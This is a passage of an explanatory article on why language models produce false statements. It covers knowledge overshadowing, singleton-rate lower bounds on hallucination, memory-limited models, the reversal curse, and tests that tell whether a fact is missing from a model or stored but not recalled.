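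The experiment connects rarity to false answers as well as missing ones. As soon as the model began to learn about the people in its training text, it also began to give confident wrong details about people who were not in it. A well-calibrated model would have spread its probability for those people according to the general statistics. The experiment's model was less confident about them than about people in the training text, so its confidence still partly reflected whether a person was unfamiliar.

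Training the model further to add the missing people did not work well. In the first few hundred steps, its accuracy on the original people collapsed and it learned very little about the new ones. Mixing in some of the original biographies only partly prevented this.

### Knowledge overshadowing

Besides having few mentions in total, a fact can be rare relative to a similar one. *Knowledge Overshadowing Causes Amalgamated Hallucination in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2024) introduced the term "knowledge overshadowing" for cases in which one part of a question dominates the others. A follow-up paper, *The Law of Knowledge Overshadowing* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025), gives the example of a model that names Kim Jong Un when asked for a famous singer in North Korea. The association between the country and its leader is so strong that the word "singer" has too little influence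 on the answer.

To measure the effect, Zhang and colleagues trained models on pairs of statements that shared most of their wording but had different answers. In one set, for instance, five descriptions of events ended with "Dubai" and one ended with "Istanbul". A model that answers "Dubai" to the sixth description has let the common answer displace the rare one, even though every statement in the training set counted as true. The relative hallucination rate, R, compares how often this happens with how often the model correctly gives the common answer:

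R = (rate of the common answer to the rare prompt) ÷ (rate of the common answer to the common prompt)

If P is the ratio of common to rare examples, the results followed a logarithmic law:

R = α log(P / P₀)

Here α and P₀ are constants that the researchers fitted to the data. Each tenfold increase in the imbalance adds the same amount to R, so moving from 5:1 to 50:1 has the same effect as moving from 10:1 to 100:1. The straight line can hold only over a limited range, since R cannot keep rising once the model always gives the common answer. Within that range, a law fitted to artificial strings of tokens predicted the hallucination rates of models later trained on ordinary sentences, and its average relative error was 8%.

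The rate also rose with the logarithm of the length of the shared wording relative to the part that distinguishes the two cases. In the question about North Korea, the distinguishing part is "singer", one token among seven. More surprisingly, larger models had higher rates. Zhang and colleagues suggest that larger models compress patterns more efficiently and so absorb the rare case into the common one. This result need not contradict the studies in which larger models answered more questions correctly, because the training sets used here isolated one kind of error and gave the model few other clues.

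Overshadowing can also affect facts that are not rare. When Zhang and colleagues asked the open model OLMo who was not a theoretical physicist known for the theory of relativity, it answered Albert Einstein. By their count, its training data had 11,365 affirmative mentions and 7,265 negated ones, a ratio of less than two to one. Asked who wrote "Scaling Laws vs Model Architectures", DeepSeek-V3 named Kaplan, who had written a better-known paper on scaling laws. Many invented references may arise this way.

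Zhang and colleagues recovered some of the displaced answers by hiding the neglected word, noting which answers became likely without it, and reducing the probability of those answers. On an artificial test, this raised the accuracy of Mistral 7B, a small open model, from 21.6% to 49.5%. The method involves no further training, so the weights must already have held enough information to produce the recovered answers. At least some overshadowing is therefore closer to failed recall than to missing knowledge.

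### Tracing false statements to training documents

With open training data, researchers can look for the origins of particular errors, as Ravichander and colleagues did for invented software packages. *OLMoTrace* (2025) describes a tool that makes such searches routine by highlighting the parts of a model's response that also occur in its training data and displaying the matching documents. For one OLMo model, it searches 3.2 billion documents containing 4.6 trillion tokens from pretraining and post-training. A match shows where the model could have picked up some wording, but not that the document caused the output. A false statement may also combine phrases from several accurate documents, so that every phrase has a match even though no document contains the whole claim.

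*Why and How LLMs Hallucinate* (2025) looked for associations instead of exact statements. For each phrase that triggered a false answer from an OLMo model, it calculated what share of the training documents containing the phrase also contained the false answer. This share correlated strongly (0.72) with how reliably the phrase triggered the error. The result supports the idea behind overshadowing in a real collection of about 400 million documents, but the study did not test for a causal effect by altering the documents.

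Models can also learn falsehoods that they generated themselves, and these errors have nothing to do with how rare the true fact was in the pretraining text. When reinforcement learning rewards a right answer, it also makes the reasoning trace before that answer more likely. *LLMs Memorize Their Own Hallucinations During Post-Training* (2026) sampled outputs with correct answers and found that up to 55% of the sentences in their reasoning traces were hallucinated. The models went on to memorize some of these falsehoods, and it made no significant difference whether the model had withdrawn the false statement later in the trace.

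### Where frequency stops explaining errors

A model has seen nothing about events after its training data ends, however widely people report them. Facts that change are harder to handle, because the old version may be common in the training data. The head of a large company is named in thousands of documents, and after a successor takes over, that repetition makes the model more likely to give the old name.

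Popular misconceptions have the same effect even when the facts have not changed. Stephanie Lin, Jacob Hilton and Owain Evans created the 817-question TruthfulQA test, which drew attention to the problem in 2021. They found that the largest models they tested were generally the least truthful, which fits the concern that learning the training text better can also reinforce its misconceptions.

Cleaner data would remove only some of these errors. Kalai and colleagues argue that models pretrained on error-free text would still produce false statements, and they derive a minimum error rate from the share of facts that appear only once in the training data.

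## Why does a model trained only on true text still make false statements?

Hallucination here means a false statement about the world. Even error-free training text never covers every fact of a given kind, such as every person's birthday, but pretraining still teaches the model to produce statements of that kind. A lower limit on the model's errors builds on an older method for estimating what a sample has missed.

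### Estimating what the text has missed

Suppose a training text consists of ten statements, each giving one person's birthday. Person A appears four times, B three times, and C, D and E once each. Alan Turing devised a way to estimate how often people missing from the text would come up in further statements, and the statistician I. J. Good published it in 1953. The Good-Turing estimate divides the number of people who appear exactly once by the number of statements. Here that is 3/10, an estimated 30% chance that the next statement is about someone new.

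This works because each of the ten statements can stand in for the next one, provided that all of them come independently from the same unchanging source. If we remove a statement about A or B, the other nine still mention that person. If we remove the statement about C, D or E, the other nine don't mention that person, so the removed statement would have been new to someone who had read only those nine. This is true of three statements in ten, so we estimate a three in ten chance that the next statement is about someone new. With only ten statements the estimate is rough, but its error shrinks roughly in proportion to one over the square root of the number of statements.

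*Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2024) connected this estimate with hallucination. The argument concerns arbitrary facts, which no rule determines. One example is the claim that Alexa Wilkins had a tuna sandwich for lunch last Tuesday at Salumeria. A phone keyboard that predicts text should give "sandwich" a good probability after "tuna". But a program that used the same probabilities to write such sentences would produce mostly false ones, because few of the possible combinations of person, meal and place ever happened. Systematic facts, such as 572 being less than 120,523, differ because a model can learn the rule behind them. Kalai and Vempala also see no clear statistical reason for a model to misreport a document in its input, since software could check the output against the document.

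In the birthday example, a model whose output resembled its source would make about 30% of its statements about new people. With no information about their birthdays, it would get 364 out of 365 of these statements wrong, so nearly 30% of its output would be false. Its statements about C, D and E could all be correct, because the text gives their birthdays. The number of facts that appear once indicates how many facts are missing, and the errors are about the missing facts.

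### The Is-It-Valid problem

Kalai and colleagues later derived a more general result by comparing two tasks, generating statements and judging them. In their Is-It-Valid problem, a classifier must label each statement as valid or as an error. Half of the test statements come from the same distribution as the training text, which contains only valid statements. The other half are chosen at random from E, the set of all plausible errors.

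Any language model can serve as the classifier, because it assigns a probability to every statement. The rule is to label a statement valid if the model gives it a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of plausible errors. The model's rate of generating errors, err, then has a lower limit:

err ≥ 2 × err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ

Here err_iiv is the share of test statements that the classifier labels wrongly, and |V| is the number of valid statements. The last term, δ, is the difference between how often the model generates statements above the threshold and how often such statements occur in the training distribution. If they make up 70% of the model's output and 60% of the training distribution, δ is 0.1.

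The inequality follows from the two ways in which the classifier can fail:

- **It accepts an error.** The model must then give that error a probability above 1/|E|. If the classifier accepts a tenth of all errors, the model generates one of them at least a tenth of the time.
- **It rejects a valid statement.** If the training distribution often produces statements below the threshold and δ is small, the model also often generates statements below the threshold. Few of these can be valid, because |V| statements with a probability of at most 1/|E| each add up to at most |V|/|E|. The rest are errors.

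Each kind of failure affects only half of the test, hence the factor of 2.

For example, a model that has to give an unknown person's birthday might assign each of the 365 dates a probability of 1/365. Every date is then below the threshold of 1/364, so the classifier rejects them all, including the right one. This makes err_iiv one half and δ zero. The lower limit on the model's error rate is therefore 1 − 1/364, or 99.7%, which is almost exactly its actual error rate of 364/365.

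A model that always answers "I don't know" never makes an error, which is consistent with the inequality. If the training text always gives a date, the model's only output never appears in that text, so δ is 1 and the lower limit is below zero.

### Why training keeps δ small

Calibration is how closely the probabilities a model assigns match how often it is right. For example, a weather forecaster is well calibrated if it rains on about 30% of the days they gave a 30% chance of rain. A small δ is a weaker requirement than calibration because it involves only one threshold. A model that gave every plausible statement the same probability would have a δ of zero without having learned anything.

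Pretraining minimizes the cross-entropy loss, which is the average of −log p̂(x), where p̂(x) is the probability that the model gives to a piece of text x. The loss is low when the model assigns high probabilities to the text that actually occurs. Now multiply all the model's probabilities above the threshold by a factor s, and rescale everything so that the total is still 1. At s = 1, the loss L changes at this rate:

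dL/ds = (share of the model's output above the threshold) − (share of the training distribution above it)

With the figures of 70% and 60%, the rate is 0.1. Because this is positive, making s slightly smaller than 1 lowers the loss. A small change in s can lower the loss whenever δ is not zero, so training should keep δ small if the model is flexible enough to make that change.

The argument concerns a model's loss on the whole distribution of text, of which the training text is only a sample. A model that only reproduced its training text could do well on that text, but it would give any new statement a probability of zero, which would make its loss on that statement infinite. To predict new text well, a model must give some probability to statements it has never seen.

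OpenAI's tests of GPT-4 are indirect evidence for this account. The base model was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions, and reinforcement learning made it less so. The evidence is indirect because, as Kalai and Vempala point out, calibration on a multiple-choice test is not the same as calibration of generated statements. The argument applies to any model trained to match a distribution of text, whether or not it generates one token at a time.

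### The bound for arbitrary facts

To get a figure from the general inequality, Kalai and colleagues defined a simplified world of "arbitrary facts". Each question has a set of possible answers, and chance determines which one is correct, independently of every other question. The training text gives either the correct answer or "I don't know", and each fact has only one wording. Some questions, such as those about famous people's birthdays, come up more often than others.

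For any training algorithm, with a probability of at least 99%,

err ≥ sr − 2/min|E| − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

The symbols have these meanings:

- **err** is the model's rate of false answers to questions that come up as often as they do in the training distribution.
- **sr** is the singleton rate, the number of questions that appear exactly once with an answer, divided by N. It is 0.3 for the ten birthday statements.
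- **N** is the number of training examples, and ln N is its natural logarithm.
- **min|E|** is the smallest number of wrong answers that any question has, which is 364 for birthdays.
- **δ** is the calibration gap described above, now measured on answers to questions.

Suppose that the singleton rate is 0.2 and δ is zero. The second term is 2/364, or about 0.005. The third term allows for chance in the sampling of the training text, and it depends heavily on N. Kalai and colleagues also proved an upper limit, which shows how low an error rate a suitable calibrated algorithm can guarantee:

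| Training examples (N) | Sampling term | Lower limit on errors | Achievable by a calibrated algorithm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 0.33 | None (negative) | 0.24 |
| 1 million | 0.12 | 0.08 | 0.21 |
| 100 million | 0.01 | 0.18 | 0.20 |

With very many examples, both limits are close to the singleton rate. The limit for a million examples is low only because the sampling term is conservative. With ten examples, the formula gives no information.

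Adding abstentions to the training text would help only partly. They count towards N but not as singletons, so they lower the singleton rate without bringing it to zero.

The general inequality also covers errors unrelated to missing facts, because a classifier can fail for other reasons. Kalai and colleagues give the example of a trigram model, an older design that predicts each word from the previous two. Given "She lost it and was completely out of" or the same sentence with "He", the model uses only "out of" to predict the next word, so it cannot choose reliably between "her mind" and "his mind". If both sentences are equally common, it is wrong at least half the time, however much text it trains on. Other errors occur because the right answer would take too much computation, as when a user asks the model to decrypt a message.

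### Testing the prediction

Testing the theory requires knowing how often each fact appears in the training text, so Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, controlled the frequencies themselves. They first trained bigram models, which predict each item from the previous one, on 10,000 film records. Each record listed an actor, a co-star, a film, a director, a genre and a year. As the singleton rate rose from 0 to 100%, the share of false records in the models' output rose from about 0 to about 50%. Miscalibration also rose, and because it is subtracted from the singleton rate in the theory, error rates below the singleton rate do not contradict the theory. But the exact relation varied with the model and the data, so the experiments are better evidence for the direction of the effect than for its size.

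Miao and Kearns then fine-tuned four older language models, two versions each of T5 and GPT-2, on invented biographies. Again, fewer singletons led to fewer hallucinations.

The theory also suggests that deliberately miscalibrating a model could reduce its errors. Miao and Kearns tested this with the smaller T5 model and a singleton rate of 28%. They repeated a random 5% of the biographies ten times in the last third of training, and the hallucination rate fell by about 40%. Accuracy on direct questions about people's details stayed roughly level after the change, but it kept improving in a run without the repetition.

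The effect of repetition varied with its timing and the model. Repetition at the start of training had no lasting effect on hallucination in the T5 models but reduced it by 8–10% in the GPT-2 models. Late repetition made the GPT-2 models worse, and combining early and late repetition did not help any of the four models.

Miao and Kearns suggest that repetition shifts a model's output towards facts it has learned well. They measure the hallucination rate as the share of false statements in freely generated text, so a model can lower its rate by writing about familiar people more often, without learning anything about the others. They warn that a model might also favor the repeated facts in unrelated text. The result is still a reason to reconsider routinely removing duplicates from training data, although Chang and colleagues found that models trained on duplicated text forgot facts faster.

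### Giving up calibration

Das and Srivastava (2026) prove in *Innovation* that giving up calibration is not enough to avoid hallucination altogether, even if some miscalibration reduces it. In their terms, a model "innovates" if it gives any probability to statements outside its training data. When all the training data are true, a model that hallucinates must innovate. Under two of Kalai and Vempala's assumptions, they show that a model that innovates almost always hallucinates too. The assumptions are that true statements are a tiny share of the plausible ones, and that every unseen statement is equally likely to be true given the training data.

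Suppose, for example, that there are at least a thousand unseen statements for every true one. A model that ever produces unseen statements then has at least a 99.9% chance of hallucinating. If 10% of its output is unseen statements, there is at least a 95% chance that 9.8% or more of its output is false. Whether the model spreads its probability over many unseen statements or concentrates it on a few, it has no basis for picking the true ones. More training data does not remove the problem as long as the model still produces unseen statements.

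When training data are incomplete, calibration therefore leads to hallucination because it forces a model to generate statements that were not in the data. A miscalibrated model can avoid hallucinating only if it never generates such statements. This restriction is severe, and it would be unnecessary for systematic facts such as sums, because a model can correctly add two numbers whose sum was not in its training data. The assumption that all unseen statements are equally likely to be true rules out this kind of generalization.

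Das and Srivastava also trained simple word-sequence models on 2,350 customer reviews and found that innovation closely tracked hallucination, as judged by people and by four language models. But the judges decided only whether a generated text could be a review, so the experiment provides little evidence about factual errors.

### Confident errors from limited memory

In the theory so far, a model errs about arbitrary facts because it has not seen them. *Hallucination is a Consequence of Space-Optimality* (Guo and Li, ICML 2026) shows that a model can make confident errors even when it has seen every fact. The paper assumes that the training data are perfect, that training works as well as possible, and that every statement outside a finite list of facts counts as false. The model only has to distinguish the facts on the list from everything else, but its memory is too small to store the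 list exactly.

A similar problem occurs in Bloom filters, compact data structures that check whether an item is on a list. A Bloom filter accepts every item on the list but also accepts some that are not. One way to get this behavior is to store a short fingerprint of each item instead of the item itself. The filter then accepts every listed item, along with any other item whose fingerprint matches a stored one.

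Guo and Li prove that something similar is the best use of limited memory when facts are rare among plausible statements and the model's confidence is scored by cross-entropy. The optimal model gives all facts the same high confidence. It gives most false statements a confidence of zero, but it gives a fraction q of them exactly the same confidence as the facts. The memory it needs depends only on q:

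bits per fact = log₂(1/q)

With 10 bits per fact, q is 1/1,024. Since each person has 364 wrong dates, the model would accept about one wrong birthday for every three people. Each extra bit halves q but never brings it to zero. A stricter confidence threshold would not help, because any threshold that excluded these errors would also exclude the facts.

Guo and Li trained small networks to recognize a list of 15,145 random letter strings. A network with one parameter per string assigned some unlisted strings the same confidence as listed ones. Placing more weight on recognizing the listed strings made these errors more common. Guo and Li also fine-tuned Qwen3.5-2B, an open language model, to recognize either 10,000 random 13-digit numbers or 10,000 real ISBNs (book identification numbers). Its scores were within 14–22% of the theoretical limit in both cases, so its earlier training on ordinary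 text did not noticeably improve the final trade-off between memory and errors.

These models judged statements and did not generate them, so the experiments do not directly show how a chatbot invents something. But the theory offers an explanation for invented references. Missing data does not easily explain them, because training text tends to cover titles well. Kalai and Vempala had already suggested that limited capacity could be a cause. If so, the weights store too little of the real title for the model to distinguish it from a plausible alternative.

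### Is hallucination inevitable?

In *Hallucination is Inevitable*, Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli (2024) make the strongest claim, arguing that no training method can eliminate hallucination. Their proof uses diagonalization. It starts with an infinite list of models and an infinite list of questions. The correct answer to the first question is defined as anything other than the first model's answer, the correct answer to the second question as anything other than the first two models' answers, and so on. Every model on the list therefore gets infinitely many questions wrong. Further training does not help, because the list can include every trained version of every model.

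The proof is valid, but it defines the truth in terms of the models' answers, so it does not show that they must get birthdays or dissertation titles wrong. Xu and colleagues also identify some real tasks that current models fail, such as writing out every string of n characters from a two-letter alphabet, which takes exponentially more time as n grows. They acknowledge that their argument does not explain hallucinations on problems within a model's computational abilities. Their main theorem also does not apply to models that can consult outside knowledge. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) repeats the diagonal argument and concludes that hallucination is inevitable.

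Suzuki, He and colleagues (2025), in *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible*, accept the proof but reject its practical importance. Users may rarely ask any of the questions in a set, even if the set is infinite. Infinitely many questions are longer than a million characters, for example, but users hardly ever ask one. Suzuki and colleagues prove that, with enough good training data and a suitable algorithm, the probability of a hallucination can be as close to zero as one likes, even if infinitely many questions still produce one. This does not conflict with the singleton bound, which applies when the data are insufficient.

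Kalai and colleagues reply that hallucinations are inevitable only for base models. They point out that a database of questions and answers and a calculator could easily be combined into a system that never hallucinates. It would answer questions in the database, such as the chemical symbol for gold, do calculations such as 3 + 8, and say "I don't know" to everything else. Strictly speaking, even a base model could avoid errors by always abstaining, but it would then fail at predicting text, which is the purpose of pretraining. Kalai and Vempala had already written that their theorem should not be taken to mean that hallucination is inevitable.

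The database example is a counterexample to the claim that every language system must hallucinate. Xu and colleagues themselves concede that a model that never answers never hallucinates, although their formal definition would count "I don't know" as a failure whenever it differs from the one correct output. Their theorem in effect covers systems that have to answer every question. A general-purpose assistant can abstain but is useful only if it answers a wide range of questions, and none of these theorems establishes how wide that range can be before errors appear. The pretraining argument also doesn't explain why assistants so often guess when they could abstain. They do so partly because scoring rules reward guessing.

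### How well the assumptions fit real text

Birthdays fit the theory well because one person's birthday reveals almost nothing about another's. Many other facts are less random. A dissertation title reflects its author's field, and a person's name is often a clue to their country. A model can use such patterns to infer some facts it has never seen, so it may make fewer errors than the bound predicts. Kalai and Vempala allow for limited departures from randomness, but the resulting bound is weaker.

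The assumption that each fact has a single wording is further from reality. A birthday can appear as "born on 7 March" in one document and "celebrated her birthday on March 7th" in another. Counting exact sentences would treat these as two singletons, although they state the same fact. Kalai and colleagues expect varied wording to produce more hallucinations than their bound. Real documents also contain many facts each. The theory counts a generated biography with one wrong date among twenty correct details as an error, just like one that is wrong throughout.

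The theory also assumes that users ask about each subject as often as it comes up in the training text. The bound is an average weighted toward famous people, who dominate that text. Users who ask mainly about obscure people will see more errors.

How common singletons are depends on the kind of fact. The 20% in the worked example is only an illustration, as is Kalai and Vempala's suggestion that half of all posts about someone's lunch might be unique. But they give two reasons to expect singletons even in a very large collection: developers remove duplicates, and in many natural collections the share of items that appear exactly once stays about the same as the collection grows. Collecting more text of the same kind may therefore not eliminate singletons.

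The bound holds even for an ideal learner that remembers every fact after one mention. Perhaps the largest gap between the theory and real models is that real models usually need many exposures, as experiments with invented facts have shown. So they also make errors about the singletons themselves and about facts with only a few mentions. The singleton rate is therefore a minimum error rate for calibrated models in the theory's simplified world, and it accounts only for facts missing from the training text. Errors beyond that minimum could come from facts that the model stored poorly or that it stored but failed to recall, and the theorem does not distinguish between these causes.

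## Is a fact the model gets wrong missing, or stored but not recalled?

Hallucination here means a false statement about the world. Researchers can test the same fact in several ways to tell whether a model lacks it or has stored it but failed to recall it. Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues tested leading models this way and found that the models had stored most of the facts they failed to recall. That proportion depends on what counts as storing and recalling a fact.

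### Ten questions about each fact

Calderon and colleagues drew their facts from the opening paragraphs of Wikipedia articles. Each fact links two things, such as a band and one of its founders. According to the article on the Scottish band Love and Money, for example, three former members of Friends Again formed the band with the bassist Bobby Paterson. The band's name appears before Paterson's in the text.

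Two tasks test whether a model has encoded the fact, meaning that it can reproduce the fact in a setting close to the text it probably learned it from. In the first, the model receives the article's text up to just before Paterson's name and has to continue it. In the second, a question about the bassist's name replaces the unfinished last sentence. The passages are typically about 100 words long and do not contain the answer.

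Four closed-book questions test whether the model can recall the fact without the passage. Two direct questions name the band and ask for the bassist, and two reverse questions name the bassist and ask for the band. In each pair, one question is close to the article's wording and the other is more conversational. The remaining four of the ten questions are multiple-choice versions of these.

The model answers each question eight times and passes if it gives more right answers than wrong ones. A fact counts as encoded if the model passes either of the two tasks with the passage. It counts as known only if the model passes all four closed-book questions. The models answer these questions with and without a reasoning trace, but do the encoding tasks only without one, because reasoning might let a model deduce an answer it had not stored.

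In the Oasis example, a model has encoded the fact if it can supply "the Boardwalk" at the end of a passage about the band's first concert. It knows the fact only if it can also answer, without the passage, where Oasis first played and which famous band first played at the Boardwalk.

The researchers ran the full test, which has 2,150 facts, on 13 models from Google and OpenAI. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote the questions, used web searches to discard ambiguous ones, and graded the answers. A second grader based on GPT-5 agreed with its grades on 98.2% of a sample. The researchers also checked 237 facts by hand because four leading models had all failed at least one question about them, and removed 43 as faulty.

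For each model, every fact then falls into one of five profiles. The table shows the percentage of facts in each profile for four of the models. Gemma 3 is a family of open models from Google, and 27B and 1B stand for 27 billion and 1 billion parameters.

| Profile | Encoded? | Known? | Gemini 3 Pro | GPT-5 | Gemma 3 27B | Gemma 3 1B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct recall | Yes | Yes, without reasoning | 72.2 | 61.6 | 36.2 | 0.9 |
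| Recall with thinking | Yes | Only with reasoning | 14.9 | 21.5 | 8.6 | 0.5 |
| Recall failure | Yes | No | 10.9 | 12.2 | 31.6 | 13.0 |
| Encoding failure | No | No | 1.6 | 4.0 | 23.1 | 85.2 |
| Inference without encoding | No | Only with reasoning | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

### What the models had stored

Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5 had encoded 95–98% of the facts. Without reasoning, they failed to recall 26–34% of all the facts even though they had encoded them. With reasoning, that share fell to 11–12%. Missing knowledge therefore explains few of their failures on this test. Gemini 3 Pro had encoded 87% of the facts it could not recall even with reasoning.

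As the Gemma 3 models grew from 1 billion to 27 billion parameters, the share of facts they had not encoded fell from 85% to 23%, while the share they had encoded but failed to recall rose from 13% to 32%. Calderon and colleagues conclude that a larger model stores more without necessarily recalling better. But in their results, the smallest Gemma model directly recalled only 6% of the facts it had encoded, compared with 47% for the largest. Recall failures became more common because the larger models had encoded many more facts, even though the largest recalled a greater share of them than the smallest did.

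The rarity of long-tail facts seems to cause missing knowledge mainly in small models and poor recall in large ones. Calderon and colleagues compared facts from the least and most visited fifths of the Wikipedia pages they used. Gemini 3 Pro had encoded 94.5% of the facts from the least visited pages and 99.5% of those from the most visited, a difference of 5 points. Among the encoded facts, it directly recalled 63.3% and 84.6% respectively, a difference of about 21 points. In smaller models such as Gemma 3 4B, the difference in encoding was much larger.

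Reverse questions were harder than direct ones for every model except Gemini 2.5 Flash. GPT-5 passed both direct questions for 82.9% of the facts it had encoded and both reverse questions for 74%.

When models trained to reason did so, they recalled 40–65% of the facts they had encoded but failed to recall without reasoning. The figure was below 20% for facts they had not encoded, which suggests that reasoning mainly helps models recall stored facts. Reasoning also helped most where recall without it was weakest. With reasoning, Gemini 3 Pro gained 20 points on the least popular facts and 11 on the most popular, and GPT-5's gap between direct and reverse questions shrank from 9 points to 2.

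### How much of the gap comes from the definitions?

Passing at least one of two tasks is much easier than passing all four of four. If a model had a 90% chance of passing each of the six tasks, with or without the passage, and its results on different tasks were independent, it would pass at least one of the two encoding tasks for 99% of facts and all four closed-book questions for 66%. This 33-point gap is about as large as GPT-5's, but it would come entirely from the definitions.

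The example exaggerates the effect because real results are not independent. A model that answers one wording correctly will usually answer the other correctly too. The asymmetry is also deliberate. Calderon and colleagues argue that reproducing a fact once is enough to show that a model has stored it, whereas real knowledge should not depend on the wording or direction of a question. But by their definition, a model that answers three of the four questions correctly still doesn't know the fact.

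The size of GPT-5's shortfall depends on what counts as knowing a fact. GPT-5 passed all four closed-book questions for about 65% of the facts it had encoded, and the two direct questions for 83%. Requiring only the direct questions would cut the shortfall by about half. It would still leave 17% of the encoded facts that GPT-5 could produce after a passage but not in answer to a plain question in the same direction. The broad pattern also held when the researchers replaced the pass mark of one half with five other values. Even at 99%, the leading models had encoded nearly all the facts.

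The encoding tasks may also be too easy because a model might sometimes guess the missing name from context. A passage about a Glasgow rock band, for example, narrows down the possible answers. The researchers used a language model to select facts that were hard to guess, but they did not measure how often a model could complete a passage about a fact it had never seen.

The choice of Wikipedia probably matters more. Developers tend to favor Wikipedia as training text, and even the least visited pages in the sample cover subjects somebody considered notable enough for an article. The 95–98% figure therefore does not apply to facts like the title of an obscure dissertation or a private person's birthday, which may appear in only one document or in none. Calderon and colleagues warn that their findings may not hold for other collections of text.

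### The reversal curse

Reverse questions account for about half of GPT-5's shortfall without reasoning, so it matters whether failing one means the model lacks the fact. Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) showed in *The Reversal Curse* that a model trained on sentences of the form "A is B" does not automatically learn to answer with A when given B. They fine-tuned GPT-3 (trained it further) on statements about invented celebrities, such as "The composer of 'Abyssal Melodies' is Uriah Hawthorne". Some statements put the description first and others put the name first, and each came in 30 paraphrases that kept the same order.

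When the training statements put the description first, the model gave the right name from the description 96.7% of the time, but the right description from the name only 0.1% of the time. When the statements put the name first, it gave the right description from the name 50% of the time and never gave the right name from the description. In these name-first cases, the model given a description assigned the correct name no higher probability than a random name from the training set, so sampling more answers would not have helped. Larger models, more data and extra examples of facts stated in both orders did not help either.

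The effect was less extreme for real celebrities. GPT-4 could name a celebrity's parent in 79% of cases, but given the parent, it named the celebrity in only 33%. For example, it could name Mary Lee Pfeiffer as Tom Cruise's mother, but not Tom Cruise as her son. Berglund and colleagues did not have GPT-4's training data, so they could only suppose that the celebrity's name came before the parent's more often than after it in that data.

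The usual explanation is the direction of training. According to *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026), training on "A is B" directly reinforces predicting B from text that contains A, but not predicting A from text that contains B. The models can reverse a statement that is in their input, so they do not lack the logic. *Memorization, Emergence, and Explaining Reversal Failures* (2026) reached the same conclusion about training direction in a controlled experiment, where training on both orders made accuracy in the two directions nearly identical.

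Training text often states a well-known fact in both orders but may state a rare fact in only one. Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, argue that this is why the reversal curse persists even with trillions of training tokens. They trained models on each text a second time with the words in reverse order, keeping names and other chosen phrases intact. This greatly improved performance on reversal tasks.

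Calderon and colleagues regard the reversal curse as a failure of recall. In their multiple-choice test, reverse questions were easier than direct ones for nine of the 13 models and about equally hard for the other four. The researchers argue that models lacking the association between the band and the club should have struggled in this format too.

However, a multiple-choice question puts the right answer into the model's input. If "Oasis" is among the options, a model can recall the club from the band, the direction in which it learned the fact. A correct answer then shows that the weights store the association from band to club, but not that they also store the reverse association.

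*The Illusion of Latent Generalization* (Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry, 2026) provides some evidence that models store the two directions of a fact separately. The paper examines training methods that reduce the reversal curse by having a model fill in hidden words anywhere in a text. These methods worked only if the model had to predict the thing that would normally come first. Measurements inside the models suggested that they stored the forward and reverse versions as distinct entries, with little sign of a single entry that worked in both directions. If the same is true of chatbots, a model that has seen a fact in only one order has the information but lacks the reverse entry, so its failure on the reverse question is partly a failure of recall and partly a gap in what it learned.

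### Memorized text that a model cannot use

Even in the forward direction, a model can store a sentence without being able to answer a question about it. Allen-Zhu and Li showed this in an earlier experiment with biographies of 100,000 invented people. Each biography had six sentences, one for each detail used in their study of storage capacity. They pretrained small models on all the biographies, then trained them to answer questions about half the people and tested them on the other half.

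When each person had a single biography, the model memorized the text almost perfectly, predicting the first token of each detail correctly more than 99% of the time. But after the question-answer training, it correctly answered only 9.7% of the questions about the other half of the people. A larger model did not help, even after 1,350 passes through the biographies. With five biographies per person, each with different wording and sentence order, accuracy rose to 96.6%.

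Varying the wording and varying the sentence order both helped. Accuracy was 41% with five differently worded biographies whose sentences were in the same order, and 70% with five versions that shuffled the same sentences.

To find out why, Allen-Zhu and Li trained simple classifiers, called probes, to read each detail from the model's internal activity at different points in a biography. With one biography per person, a probe could hardly identify the employer until the word just before the employer's name, where its accuracy jumped to nearly 100%. The model had linked the employer to the preceding text, such as the birth date and the university, rather than to the person. A question that gives only the person's name leaves out most of that text. With varied and shuffled biographies, the probe could identify all six details almost perfectly before the first of them appeared.

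Recall failures may not always be fixable after pretraining. Allen-Zhu and Li's model trained on single biographies could complete the memorized text but failed plain questions about it. By Calderon and colleagues' test, its facts would have counted as encoded and its errors as recall failures, for which they recommend changes after pretraining. But none of the question-answer training that Allen-Zhu and Li tried made these facts usable. Changing the pretraining text did, either by varying the biographies or by mixing in questions and answers from the start.

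The experiment may also explain why rare facts can be stored but hard to recall. A popular fact appears in many documents, in different words and next to different details, while a rare one may have only a few similar mentions. Real models are unlikely to fail as completely as the one in the experiment, because web text is less uniform than the single biographies, and varied text about some people also helped that model answer questions about others.

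### Rephrasing the question

Kim and colleagues use a simpler test, which needs neither the training text nor a passage from it. If a model answers a question wrongly, they ask it again in up to 30 paraphrases, with different instructions and with different amounts of randomness in the choice of tokens. The paraphrases must keep the meaning and add no hints. The wrong answer then gets one of three labels:

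- **Semantic illusion:** at least one version of the question produces the right answer.
- **Confabulation:** no version produces the right answer, and the model never expresses doubt.
- **Expressed uncertainty:** no version produces the right answer, but the model expresses doubt at least once.

Kim and colleagues take the term "semantic illusion" from psychology. Many people answer "two" when asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark, although they know that the ark was Noah's. Kim and colleagues count only semantic illusions and confabulations as hallucinations, because when an answer is worded with doubt, readers know it may be wrong.

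The tests used two small open models, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 12B, on trivia and other short factual questions. With ten rephrasings, 62% of the errors were semantic illusions, 36% were confabulations and 2% were expressed uncertainty. Adding an instruction inviting the models to say "I don't know" cut confabulations to 4% and raised expressed uncertainty to 32%, while semantic illusions stayed about the same. The number of confabulations therefore depends heavily on whether the models are told they can abstain.

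Kim and colleagues treat the confabulation rate as an upper limit on inaccessible knowledge, since one more paraphrase might still produce the right answer. Some semantic illusions, however, may be lucky guesses. The model typically answered these correctly in only 13–17% of the paraphrases, and a model with a one in ten chance of guessing right would succeed at least once in 30 independent attempts 96% of the time. The researchers checked that their paraphrases did not make the right answer more likely on average, but that does not rule out guessing. The labels were fairly stable after about ten paraphrases.

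#### One fact, two labels

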